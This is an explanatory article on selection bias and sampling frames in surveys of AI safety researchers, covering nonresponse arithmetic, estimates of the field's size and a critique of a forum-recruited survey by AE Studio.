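# Sampling frames and selection bias in surveys of AI safety researchers

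## What a survey sample can and cannot represent

A sampling frame is the list or channel a surveyor uses to reach the people a survey is about. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people in a sample differ from those outside it on what the survey measures. Surveys of AI safety researchers cover questions such as how likely an AI catastrophe is, when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) will arrive, and which lines of research deserve more money. People often quote the answers as the view of "the field", although nobody has a complete list of the people in it and even its size is only estimated.

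AI safety research studies the risks that AI systems pose, including human extinction, and ways to reduce them. Much of the field's early writing appeared on LessWrong, a discussion website at the centre of the self-described rationalist community. Much of the field's staff and money has come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the research group AI Impacts, which runs a large survey of AI researchers, has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. The article adds that some researchers suspect the effective altruism movement influenced how the group framed its questions on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). A better sample would not address this concern about wording, and the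 problems below would remain even if every question were neutral.

One source for the claim that AI safety researchers put existential risk at 25% is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), which reports the answers of 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organizers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. According to the write-up, these are the views of a self-selected group who had probably already concluded that the risk deserved their attention.

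Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* surveyed AI researchers in general, and only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two results are compatible, since a person can put the risk at 25% and still worry more about something nearer. But the surveys asked different people as well as different questions, and the published numbers alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from each difference.

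### From a field to a figure

The *target population* is the whole group that a surveyor wants to describe, such as everyone who does AI safety research for a living. The surveyor chooses its boundary, and others sometimes dispute that choice. In the comments on the summit survey, a reader named titotal pointed out that people who worry about present-day harms but do not expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Their absence is a defect only if "AI safety" was supposed to include them.

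A survey draws its sample from a *sampling frame*. For its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts uses the author lists of leading AI conferences. *Coverage error* occurs when a frame omits some of the target population or includes people outside it. If the target were AI safety researchers, a conference author list would omit those who publish only on LessWrong and include many people who have never worked on safety.

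Coverage is hard to define without a sampling frame. OPRE (2024), the research office of a US government agency, makes this point about opt-in online panels, where some people have no chance of entering and no list exists from which to count them. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013), in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, written for the professional body of US pollsters (the American Association for Public Opinion Research), prefer the term "exclusion bias" for such cases, because most of the target population probably never had a chance of inclusion. A survey link posted on a forum for a week excludes every researcher who did not visit the forum that week.

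The *response rate* is the share of eligible invited people who answer. If a surveyor emails 200 eligible researchers at safety organizations and 50 reply, the response rate is 25%. She can't calculate a rate for a survey link posted on LessWrong, because nobody knows how many eligible people saw the post. *Nonresponse bias* arises when the invited people who answer differ from those who don't, for example if researchers who think AI poses little danger are less likely to reply.

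*Self-selection* means that respondents decide to enter the sample themselves, as when a LessWrong reader notices the link, finds the topic interesting and clicks. Nonresponse also involves a decision, but the surveyor at least knows whom she invited. According to Baker and colleagues, volunteers' participation probabilities are effectively unknown.

A *convenience sample* consists of whoever was easy to reach, such as people who pass a table at an AI safety conference. A *purposive sample* consists of people the researcher picked for their knowledge or position, such as the heads of twenty safety teams. Purposive samples are more careful for some uses, but matching the population on the characteristics that guided the choice does not guarantee a match on others. Baker and colleagues cite an Italian purposive sample from 1929 that agreed well with the whole country on the averages of seven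 control characteristics. The statistician Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper laid the basis for modern sampling, observed that the agreement was often poor on other characteristics. A panel of AI safety experts could similarly match the field on employer and seniority but misrepresent its risk estimates.

The standard alternative is a probability sample, which AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) defines as one drawn from a known frame in which each person has a known, non-zero probability of selection. Without a list of AI safety researchers, a surveyor can draw such a sample only from a part of the field that has a list, such as the staff of named organizations.

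### How large nonresponse bias can be

For an average, nonresponse bias follows from simple arithmetic. Let r be the response rate. The mean over everyone the surveyor invited is r times the respondents' mean plus (1 − r) times the mean that the nonrespondents would have given. Subtract this from the respondents' mean, which is all that the surveyor sees, and what remains is the bias:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (mean of respondents − mean of nonrespondents)

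Suppose a surveyor asks every member of a field for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Forty percent respond, and their mean answer is 0.40. The other 60 percent would have given a mean of 0.20. The true mean is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.28, so the survey's estimate of 0.40 is too high by 0.12. This bias equals the nonresponse rate (0.6) times the difference between the two groups' means (0.20).

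A similar formula applies to coverage. *Appendix F PIAAC National Supplement 2013-14 Nonresponse Bias Procedures*, a methods document for a US survey of adult skills, presents the two together and explains that bias from undercoverage can be substantial when the frame omits a large share of the population and the omitted people differ greatly from the rest. In the invented case, suppose the frame covered only the half of the field that reads a certain forum, and the other half would have given a mean of 0.10. The mean of the entire target population is then 0.19. Coverage adds an error of 0.09 to the 0.12 from nonresponse, and the published 0.40 is more than twice the true mean. The two errors can also cancel if the frame leaves out the most worried people while the least worried decline to answer. A surveyor who knows only the respondents' answers cannot tell whether the errors have added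 up or cancelled.

Nonresponse bias depends on both the nonresponse rate and the difference between respondents and nonrespondents, and a reader usually knows only the rate. A response rate of 20% leaves room for a large bias, but if respondents and nonrespondents hold the same views on average, the bias is zero. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) reviews the evidence on how often this happens. In a 2008 compilation of 59 studies, the survey methodologists Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and their measures of bias. The review also describes a comparison of a five-day poll with a 25% response rate and a longer, more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

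The exceptions tend to occur when the trait being measured is linked to willingness to answer surveys. People who volunteer are more willing to respond, so surveys with low response rates overstate how common volunteering is. The National Research Council notes that this gap persists within demographic groups, so the usual remedy of weighting (counting some respondents more than others to match known population shares) does not remove it. Pew Research Center found substantial bias in its phone polls on volunteering, but not on party affiliation or religion. The polls overstated the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organization by about 16 percentage points.

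More recent work disagrees about whether lower response rates bring more bias. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, analysed 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020 and found that response rates fell without any matching rise in nonresponse bias. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, by Cornesse and Bosnjak, which found more bias where response rates were lower. They measured bias through the sex of the respondents, which is a weak test for an opinion survey because sex has little to do with the subject of most questionnaires, whereas a researcher's opinion about AI risk may well affect whether they answer a questionnaire about it.

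That makes the volunteering case the closer parallel, though the direction of the bias is not obvious. Researchers who expect a catastrophe may be more likely to respond because they want their views on record, or less likely because they are too busy.

### Sampling error and the margin of error

Sampling error is a different thing from bias. It is the chance variation that comes from asking some people rather than all of them, and it would be there even if everyone in a randomly chosen sample answered. The margin of error measures it. For a proportion p, from a simple random sample of n people out of a population of N, the usual 95% margin is

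margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

The second square root is the finite population correction. National pollsters leave it out because N is so large that the term is practically 1. It matters in a small field because each response covers a noticeable share of the population, and the margin of error falls to zero when n equals N.

For 125 respondents drawn at random from a population of 600, the margin of error is largest when p is 0.5. At that value, the margin before the finite population correction is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 125), or about 8.8 percentage points. Multiplying by the correction, √(475 / 599), or about 0.89, reduces it to 7.8 points, which rounds to 8. If half of the 125 say yes to a question, the surveyor can report 50%, plus or minus 8 points.

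The 8-point margin of error means that about 95 of every 100 random samples of 125 names would land within 8 points of the truth. The same calculation is meaningless for a self-selected sample because there was no random draw, and so no set of possible draws for the 95% to refer to. The formula uses only n, N and p, and doesn't account for how people came to answer. It would therefore give 125 volunteers from a single online forum the same 8-point margin as 125 people chosen at random.

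Baker and colleagues therefore hold that the margin of sampling error is not appropriate for nonprobability samples, but they do not think estimates from such samples should be presented as free of error. A researcher can model statistically how people entered the sample and compute an interval from that model, though the interval's reliability depends on the model's assumptions. AAPOR's current rules are consistent with this view. Researchers may report a measure of precision for a nonprobability sample only if they describe the underlying model in detail. Otherwise, they must state that the sample was a nonprobability one, that they offer no measure of precision, and what this may mean for inference.

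### Why more respondents do not help

Sampling error shrinks as a sample grows, but bias does not, because the bias formula does not include the number of respondents. In a yes-or-no version of the invented case, 240 people in a field of 600 respond and 40% of them say yes. Only 20% of the 360 nonrespondents would have said yes, so the true share is 28%. A surveyor who treats the 240 as a random sample gets a margin of error of just under 5 points and reports a range of 35% to 45%. If the field were ten times as large and people responded and answered in the same proportions, the 2,400 responses would reduce the margin to 1.5 points and narrow the range to between 38.5% and 41.5%, but the true share would still be 28%.

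In the classic real case, the American magazine *Literary Digest* sent out 10 million straw-poll ballots before the 1936 presidential election, got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner. George Gallup's poll predicted the right one. Baker and colleagues add that the magazine had called every election from 1920 until then correctly and that Gallup's sample was not random either, which accounts of the case often omit. A biased method can predict correctly for years if its bias happens not to affect the result.

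Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much damage a given amount of selection does. The error of a sample average, he showed, is always the product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers differ. The correlation ρ is between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample, calculated across the whole population. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people select themselves. If people answer truthfully, the identity is exact however the sample came about. When the surveyor has invited everyone, it gives the same number as the nonresponse formula.

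Using a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated the correlation ρ at about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. Even a correlation this small implies that answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share no better than a simple random sample of about 400. In what Meng calls the big data paradox, a larger biased sample makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

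The same ρ does far less harm in a field of a few hundred people than in a large population, because the error from selection, measured in standard errors of a random sample, is √(N − 1) × ρ. With N at 600, a correlation of 0.005 is negligible, and even 0.05 produces an error of only about 1.2 standard errors. But ρ may be much larger when the topic of a survey is also the reason to answer it. In the invented yes-or-no case, ρ is about 0.22, and by Meng's method the sets of 240 and 2,400 answers are each worth about 14 random answers.

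Analyzing the answers alone would not reveal this, because the data cover only people who responded and so hold no direct information on how responding relates to opinion. Meng could estimate ρ only because an election later revealed the true vote shares. No comparable event will reveal the true average opinion of AI safety researchers, so any estimate of the bias has to draw on outside information or assumptions. Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters report a "total margin of error" that covers sampling error and every other kind, based on the largest error that could occur, though this margin would be very wide for most surveys.

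Surveys of small fields can reduce selection bias by asking nearly everyone, which national pollsters cannot do. According to *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, a sample of 99% of a population will have almost no error even if the selection was somewhat biased, but large samples short of that point gain much less than intuition suggests. In the invented case, with the same gap of 0.20 between respondents and nonrespondents, raising the response rate from 40% to 60% still leaves a bias of 0.08, while a rate of 90% would cut it to 0.02. For a field of 600, reaching 90% would require a list of all 600 people and 540 completed questionnaires.

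## Who counts as an AI safety researcher

The examples above use a field of 600 people, which is close to a real estimate. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, Stephen McAleese estimated that technical AI safety research had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two people who each spend half the work week on safety count as one FTE. Counting everyone who has written a conference paper on a safety topic instead gives more than 9,000 people. Depending on the definition, the same set of answers may come from a fifth of the field or from about 1% of it.

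### Rules of inclusion

Surveys and counts of the field rely on some mix of five rules. The easiest to apply is self-description, where the surveyor asks people whether they do AI safety research and accepts their answers. This rule includes students and hobbyists who feel part of the field but misses people who do the same work under another name.

Employment at a listed organization is easier to check, but someone has to draw up the list, and the survey excludes researchers whose employers aren't on it. A surveyor can also ask the head of each organization to nominate its safety researchers. The head knows who does the work better than an outsider reading a team page, but may forget people who spend only part of their time on it.

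Some lists admit people who have completed a training fellowship such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. AI safety fellowships will train an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than three times McAleese's total for technical researchers, but not all of these fellows will stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and the share may well be lower for less selective programs.

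Under a publication rule, anyone who has written or co-written a paper on a safety topic counts as a safety researcher, regardless of how they describe themselves or who employs them. The hard part is deciding which topics are safety topics.

### McAleese's counts

McAleese first counted the field in 2022 and found about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with about 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work, which includes governance and policy. He defined AI safety as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, and left out topics such as self-driving car safety and bias in AI systems. His technical total included about 80 people outside the organizations on his list, such as independent researchers, other academics and trainees. He found them by looking up everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on making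 AI systems do what people intend.

Readers disputed the non-technical count from the start. One argued that an early figure of 93 should be closer to 55, because policy institutes such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) employ many researchers but only a few who work on AI safety. McAleese cut several entries and kept CSET at 10, but his 2025 table lists it at 20.

For the 2025 count, McAleese listed every technical AI safety organization he could find, with its founding year and an estimate of its full-time equivalent staff (FTEs). He describes each estimate as an intuitive guess based on the organization's team page, LinkedIn, the research it had produced and the names on that research. The list has 70 organizations and 629 FTEs, or 67 organizations and 604 FTEs without those that have closed. A separate list of 49 non-technical organizations adds 500 FTEs, for a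 total of about 1,100.

The entries are rough guesses, and about a third of the technical ones are exactly 5 or 10. Five organizations account for 30% of the active total: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities (31), Google DeepMind (30) and Apart Research (30). A mistake about one large employer can therefore change the total more than a dozen mistakes about small ones.

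The boundary also seems to have moved since 2022. The newer technical list includes several AI security companies. The non-technical list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on the present-day effects of AI and are counted at 15 FTEs each. Some of the apparent growth from 400 to 1,100 may come from a wider definition, though McAleese's figures do not show how much.

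### The dispute over the 2025 count

Readers of the 2025 post were surprised by the low figures for the AI companies. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and had estimated their size partly from the companies' research agendas and output. He accepted that he might have underestimated fast-growing teams. He also acknowledged that a company may have many employees who work on safety part of the time, and that together they could add considerably to its FTEs. The FTE is in principle the right unit for such people, but a team page does not show how much of their time they spend on safety.

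A later estimate of safety staff at the companies is much higher. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese listed 15 technical and 10 governance FTEs at OpenAI, and 105 FTEs of both kinds across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but had no entry for xAI.

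Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference at OpenAI. More plausibly, Olson's count includes more kinds of "safety" jobs than McAleese's. McAleese looked for research teams, but a company may also use the word for people who handle misuse or protect vulnerable users. Mentat points out that Olson's figure doesn't come with a definition either. Using Olson's number instead of McAleese's for these companies would raise his total for the field from 1,100 to nearly 1,400.

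Another reader noticed that the technical table mistakenly listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The reader wondered whether one row was the core team and the other the volunteers at its hackathons. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the corrected table has a single entry of 30 and an active total of 604 instead of 620.

The most serious objection came from a reader who compared the graphs in the two posts. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but in 2025 he estimated more than 100 for the same year. His revisions to past years were all upward, as they would be if he kept finding people who had already been in the field for years. The reader reasoned that if this pattern continued, the true current figure was probably 50–100% higher than McAleese's estimate of 604 technical FTEs, or about 900 to 1,200.

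McAleese said he revised the figures because he had added more organizations and changed how he projected their sizes into the past. In 2022 he assumed that each organization began with one person and grew steadily to its present size. In 2025 he assumed that each had been its present size since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety FTEs as far back as 2010. A reader who had been around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing such research then, while the new graph showed about 50. McAleese agreed that the graph was too high.

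Only one of McAleese's two explanations for the revisions supports the objection. The organizations he overlooked in 2022 are good evidence that he is overlooking others now. The new projection raised the figures for past years, but the revisions it caused are not evidence of a current undercount. Nobody has separated the two effects, so an undercount of 50–100% is better read as a possibility than as an estimate. The projection also makes growth look slower than it was by inflating the early years, so McAleese's figure of 21% a year for technical FTEs is probably too low.

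People with inside knowledge corrected his estimates both upward and downward. He had estimated 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member put the number at about 18. He had estimated 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member guessed that only a quarter of its work concerned the risks of transformative AI. The technical count may therefore be too low and the non-technical count too high. Capture–recapture estimation, which infers the size of a population from the overlap between separate lists, could test the technical figure better than more guesses about single employers.

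Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026. At 21% growth, McAleese's 604 technical FTEs would have become about 730 a year later.

### Counts from publications

A list of organizations largely misses people who study safety elsewhere, who now write most of the safety papers at conferences. Only about one in six of the safety papers accepted by two leading machine learning conferences in 2026 was connected to a known safety organization, training program or funder. Several recent studies therefore start from papers instead.

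Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of academic literature for papers on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which they finished in November 2023, returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after dropping those that were not mainly about AI, those whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, and those too tied to one application to offer general lessons.

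The largest group of these papers deals with noise and outliers, for example how to train an image classifier when some of its training labels are wrong. Few discuss human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use this to argue against defining the field by existential risk. They say such a definition may exclude people who are committed to safety but approach it differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the extinction scenarios to resist safety measures.

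The review's search terms included "robust", so it was bound to find many papers on robustness. The requirement that each paper present safety as a reason for the work partly addresses this problem. But a person who once gave safety as a reason for a paper on noisy labels may never have thought of herself as an AI safety researcher. The review also leaves out discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as its authors acknowledge, so it undercounts the people forum surveys reach most easily.

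*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Its ethics sample is the complete proceedings of two specialist conferences, 1,775 papers in all. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers to their earlier collection, for a total of 1,780. The safety sample therefore depends partly on a list of names, as McAleese's count does. It also includes preprints, which many safety researchers publish instead of, or long before, a conference paper.

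*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts people, which neither study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh does. It started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to decide whether each one belonged. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. It classified a paper as "pure" safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. It classified authors the same way, by pooling the keywords of all their papers.

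On this definition there are 9,634 pure safety authors, 7,264 pure ethics authors and 3,792 mixed ones. But 87% of the pure safety authors have only one paper in the collection, leaving 1,233 with two or more. Some of the single-paper authors will be students who have since moved on, or co-authors who helped with one experiment. Requiring two papers creates a different problem. One ethics keyword in any paper makes a safety author mixed, so people with more papers have more chances of being classed as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% are mixed, compared with 18% of all authors.

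*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) showed how much depends on the definition by classifying many of the same papers under a narrower rule. Silva's safety class covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva puts work on robustness and explanation for ordinary models in a separate class called reliability. Language models applied these definitions to the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences and confirmed 2,182 as safety research.

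Silva could match 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety. Only 27.3% of them counted as safety papers under the narrower rule, while 32.1% fell under general machine learning, 31.0% under reliability and 9.6% under ethics. Agreement was much higher for ethics, where 81.1% of the matched papers kept their label. AI ethics researchers are apparently easier to recognize from their papers than AI safety researchers are.

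Applying a written rule still requires judgment. When Silva gave the same instructions to a second language model, the two models agreed for 85% of papers on whether safety or ethics was at least a joint main goal. Most papers passed this test, so much of that agreement could have been chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46.

Silva chose the narrow definition because it matches the one AI companies use in their own safety policies, but criticizes it for treating racial harm as a matter of ethics rather than safety. The definition also fails to isolate experts on catastrophe. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 papers. A total of 28 papers cover controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. An author in this collection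 may know a lot about how language models work internally without having a more carefully considered view of extinction than colleagues in other fields.

### Five people at the boundary

An engineer at an AI company who spends two days a week on safety is 0.4 of a full-time equivalent, but McAleese counted full-time teams, so she probably adds nothing to his total. A survey would count her as one person or not at all. Her invitation may depend on her manager, and she may or may not call herself a safety researcher depending on what she was doing that month. A publication rule would include her only if the company published the work with her name on it.

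Only a rule based on publications is likely to count a professor who studies robustness but avoids the word "safety". He does not work for a safety organization, did not attend a safety fellowship and would ignore a survey for alignment researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh might include him, depending on how he motivates his papers. Under Silva's rules, work on adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, counts as reliability if the model is a narrow image classifier and as safety if it is a large language model, even if the method is the same.

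McAleese's non-technical count includes an AI ethics scholar if she works at the AI Now Institute, but not if she does the same research in a sociology department. Silva would classify her work on social bias in language models as ethics unless she treated it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models, for instance by building a harmlessness benchmark. Roytburg and Miller would call her mixed if any of their safety keywords appeared in her papers. She might well answer a survey of people at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which invites both the ethics and safety communities, but never see one posted on LessWrong.

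A researcher in China may fit every definition and still be missing from the count. Only one group on McAleese's technical list is identified as Chinese, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, which accounts for 10 of the 604 active FTEs. The non-technical list has a few more, including Concordia AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. One reader objected that many Chinese groups were absent, including some that describe their own work as AI safety. A count based on conference papers includes researchers in China who publish at those conferences, but an English-language survey on a Western forum very likely underrepresents them, even if it is open to everyone.

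Unlike the robustness professor, an independent researcher without funding calls herself an AI safety researcher, reads the forums daily and will probably answer any survey she finds there. But she has no employer to list or nominate her, and Roytburg and Miller, who excluded even preprints, would miss her if she posts her work online instead of submitting it to conferences. McAleese's 2022 count could have included her among the 80 people outside his listed organizations. His 2025 list has no such category, although it gives Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy a row each.

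Under the wide definition of an AI safety researcher, forum surveys will tend to include too many independent researchers and too few professors who work on robustness. A survey that reaches people through their employers will include few people from either group.

### How the definition changes a survey's coverage

About 125 alignment researchers answered a survey by the company AE Studio, so 125 is a realistic number of respondents. The table shows what share of the field 125 respondents would be under each definition, assuming all of them meet it.

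| Who counts | Size of the field | Share that 125 respondents make up |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs in 2025, McAleese | 604 | 21% |
| The same, if the count is 50–100% too low | 906–1,208 | 10–14% |
| Technical and non-technical FTEs, McAleese | 1,104 | 11% |
| Pure safety authors with two or more papers, Roytburg and Miller | 1,233 | 10% |
| All pure safety authors, Roytburg and Miller | 9,634 | 1.3% |
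| Pure safety and mixed authors, Roytburg and Miller | 13,426 | 0.9% |

A narrower reading of the literature gives an intermediate figure. If authors divided in the same proportions as the papers Silva reclassified, about 2,600 of the 9,634 would remain, and 125 respondents would be just under 5% of them. This is a rough estimate, since authors who write several papers may not divide the way papers do.

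The rows measure different things, so similar totals can cover different people. McAleese's 1,104 FTEs include policy staff who have never written a conference paper, while the 1,233 authors with two or more papers include robustness researchers he did not look for. His figures describe one moment, but the author counts include everyone who published over almost six years, even those who have since left. Even the 21% is probably too high, because respondents are people rather than FTEs. If 800 people, some part-time, made up the 604 FTEs, the share would be 16%.

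The size of the field hardly affects sampling error. The earlier margin of 7.8 percentage points for a random sample of 125 rises only to 8.7 points in a field of 9,634. Field size has a larger effect on bias. Suppose half of the 125 respondents expect a catastrophe and the proportion among everyone else in the field is 20 points lower. The survey then overstates the true figure by about 16 points in the smaller field and nearly 20 in the larger.

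That comparison keeps the 20-point gap fixed, which probably understates the survey's error. The wider definition adds mostly people who came to safety through robustness, reliability or general machine learning, and there is little reason to expect their views on extinction to match those of people who joined the field because of it. If the gap in the larger field were 35 points, the error would be about 35 points, because the 125 respondents are too small a share of that field to have much effect on its true average.

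## Open calls on forums

AE Studio found nearly all of its 125 respondents by posting a link on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. An open call is easy to run, but the surveyor has almost no control over who enters the sample.

### How an open link selects

A researcher has to do four things before her answers appear in the results. She has to read the forum, see the post before newer ones push it down the page, feel that the call is addressed to her, and find the time to finish. Her chance of being in the sample is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that she has passed the earlier steps:

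chance of inclusion = P(reads the forum) × P(sees the post) × P(feels addressed) × P(finishes)

Moderate differences at each step multiply into a very large one. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 for forum regulars, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for professors who work on robustness. About 17.3% of the regulars and 0.18% of the professors would then end up in the sample, which makes a regular 96 times as likely to be included. If the field had 300 of each, the surveyor could expect about 52 regulars and perhaps one professor.

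Readers of an open call must decide for themselves whether they belong to the group being surveyed. In the comments on *Survey for alignment researchers!*, the post in which AE Studio linked to its survey, a reader asked whether "alignment researcher" included people who had taken an introductory course, people in training programs, or somebody who had never posted on LessWrong. AE Studio replied that it would encourage "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part, but people who had already decided that the survey was not for them were unlikely to find that reply in the comments.

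The same thing happened with AE Studio's parallel survey of effective altruists. In a comment on Berg, Rosenblatt and Hodgeson's *Survey for EAs* (2024), a man who donated to EA causes and volunteered for an animal charity asked whether the organizers wanted people like him, because the form counted people as "actively involved" only if they worked more than five hours a week on a cause. Berg told him they did, and he said he would fill it in. Others with the same doubt may have closed the page without asking.

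The time a survey takes also affects who completes it. AE Studio said its survey would take 10 to 15 minutes, but one reader needed 30, including the optional written answers. Another needed 20, and added that people who comment on a survey's length are also a selected group.

An open call has no response rate, and page views can't be used to calculate one because they include repeat visits and readers who do no research. The nearest substitute is an outside estimate. The research group Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, a large recurring questionnaire for the effective altruism movement. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* compared the number of respondents with figures from a separate survey of local EA groups. The comparison implied that about 40% of EA Forum members had taken the EA Survey. That estimate is probably too high for the forum's readers as a whole, because people who answer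 one survey are more likely to answer another.

The same document has direct evidence that the recruitment channel affects who responds. In the 2020 EA Survey, men made up 59% of the people who arrived through a link shared by another respondent and 83% of those who came through an email to earlier participants, though both groups filled in the same questionnaire. Rethink Priorities does not treat these figures as realistic limits on the share of men in the whole movement, since neither group could make up nearly all of it. But a survey that had used only one of the two links would have reported a very different gender balance.

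### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research program, posted its call in February 2024. It promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organization of the respondent's choice for every alignment researcher who completed the form. It stopped paying for new responses on 9 March, when this survey and its companions had raised about $10,000. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) thanked about 125 alignment researchers for their data. A version for the forums, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, covers both effective altruists and alignment researchers and drew most of the criticism.

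Men outnumbered women in the alignment sample by almost nine to one, and most respondents were under 30. About 75% had done alignment work for more than a year, but only about 40% for two years or more. About 80% had some funding for their work, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organization. Roughly 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative.

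More than 60% of respondents supported "pausing or dramatically slowing" AI development. Most did not believe that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrived, and most did not expect AGI within five years. These opinions date from early 2024, and since then the field has grown and AI has advanced a great deal.

AE Studio also asked respondents to predict the views of the alignment community as a whole, and was surprised by how often the predictions differed from the respondents' own views. For instance, respondents predicted that the community would expect AGI within five years. AE Studio concluded that alignment researchers misjudge one another. However, the respondents may have described the community correctly, and the 125 people who answered may not have been typical of it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because its only measure of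 the community's views is the respondents' own answers.

### The dispute over who answered

The most detailed criticism came from a reader who had started the questionnaire and given up. He found it long, disliked several of the compulsory questions, and doubted that an unfamiliar for-profit company would attract a useful sample. He expected the people who finished to be junior, less involved in the field, often not fully employed in it, and inclined to put a low value on their time. He guessed that the "organization leaders" among them mostly ran small or informal groups. He called all this speculation, but he was himself a nonrespondent, and surveyors rarely hear nonrespondents' reasons.

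AE Studio replied that a sample's quality should be judged by who is in it, and cited the share of respondents with funding, the share with more than a year's experience, and the employers respondents named. On the value of time, it calculated that $40 for 15 minutes is $160 an hour, about the hourly pay of someone who earns $330,000 a year.

The funding figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since "some form" of funding could be a stipend for a trainee. The figures on experience are more useful. If 75% had more than one year and 40% had at least two, the median respondent had between one and two. Whether that is unusually junior depends on how fast the field was growing. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated that the number of technical staff grew by 21% a year. At that rate, if nobody left, 68% of researchers would have had at least two years of experience. Growth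 would have to be 58% a year for that share to fall to 40%. McAleese's growth rate is probably too low, and some people leave and are replaced by newcomers, so the true share was likely below 68%. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the critic was at least partly right about seniority.

He has less evidence for his claim about leaders. The active technical organizations on McAleese's list average nine full-time equivalents each, so if two people led each one, leaders would make up 22% of the field. A share of 18% is about what a representative sample would produce. That share doesn't show whether the 22 or so leaders who responded ran large organizations or two-person projects.

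The survey had nine male respondents for every female respondent. In the comments, a representative of the MATS training program reported a ratio of about four men to one woman among its participants in the winter of 2023–24, and twelve to one among their mentors. The survey's ratio is closer to that of the mentors. This would be evidence that the respondents were not mostly beginners, except that an audience drawn from LessWrong could be heavily male at every level of seniority.

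#### What the list of employers shows

AE Studio published the name of every organization that at least one respondent chose to disclose. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research, METR and FAR AI. It has 25 entries, but AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program that takes many newcomers, appears twice, once under its full name and once as "AISC".

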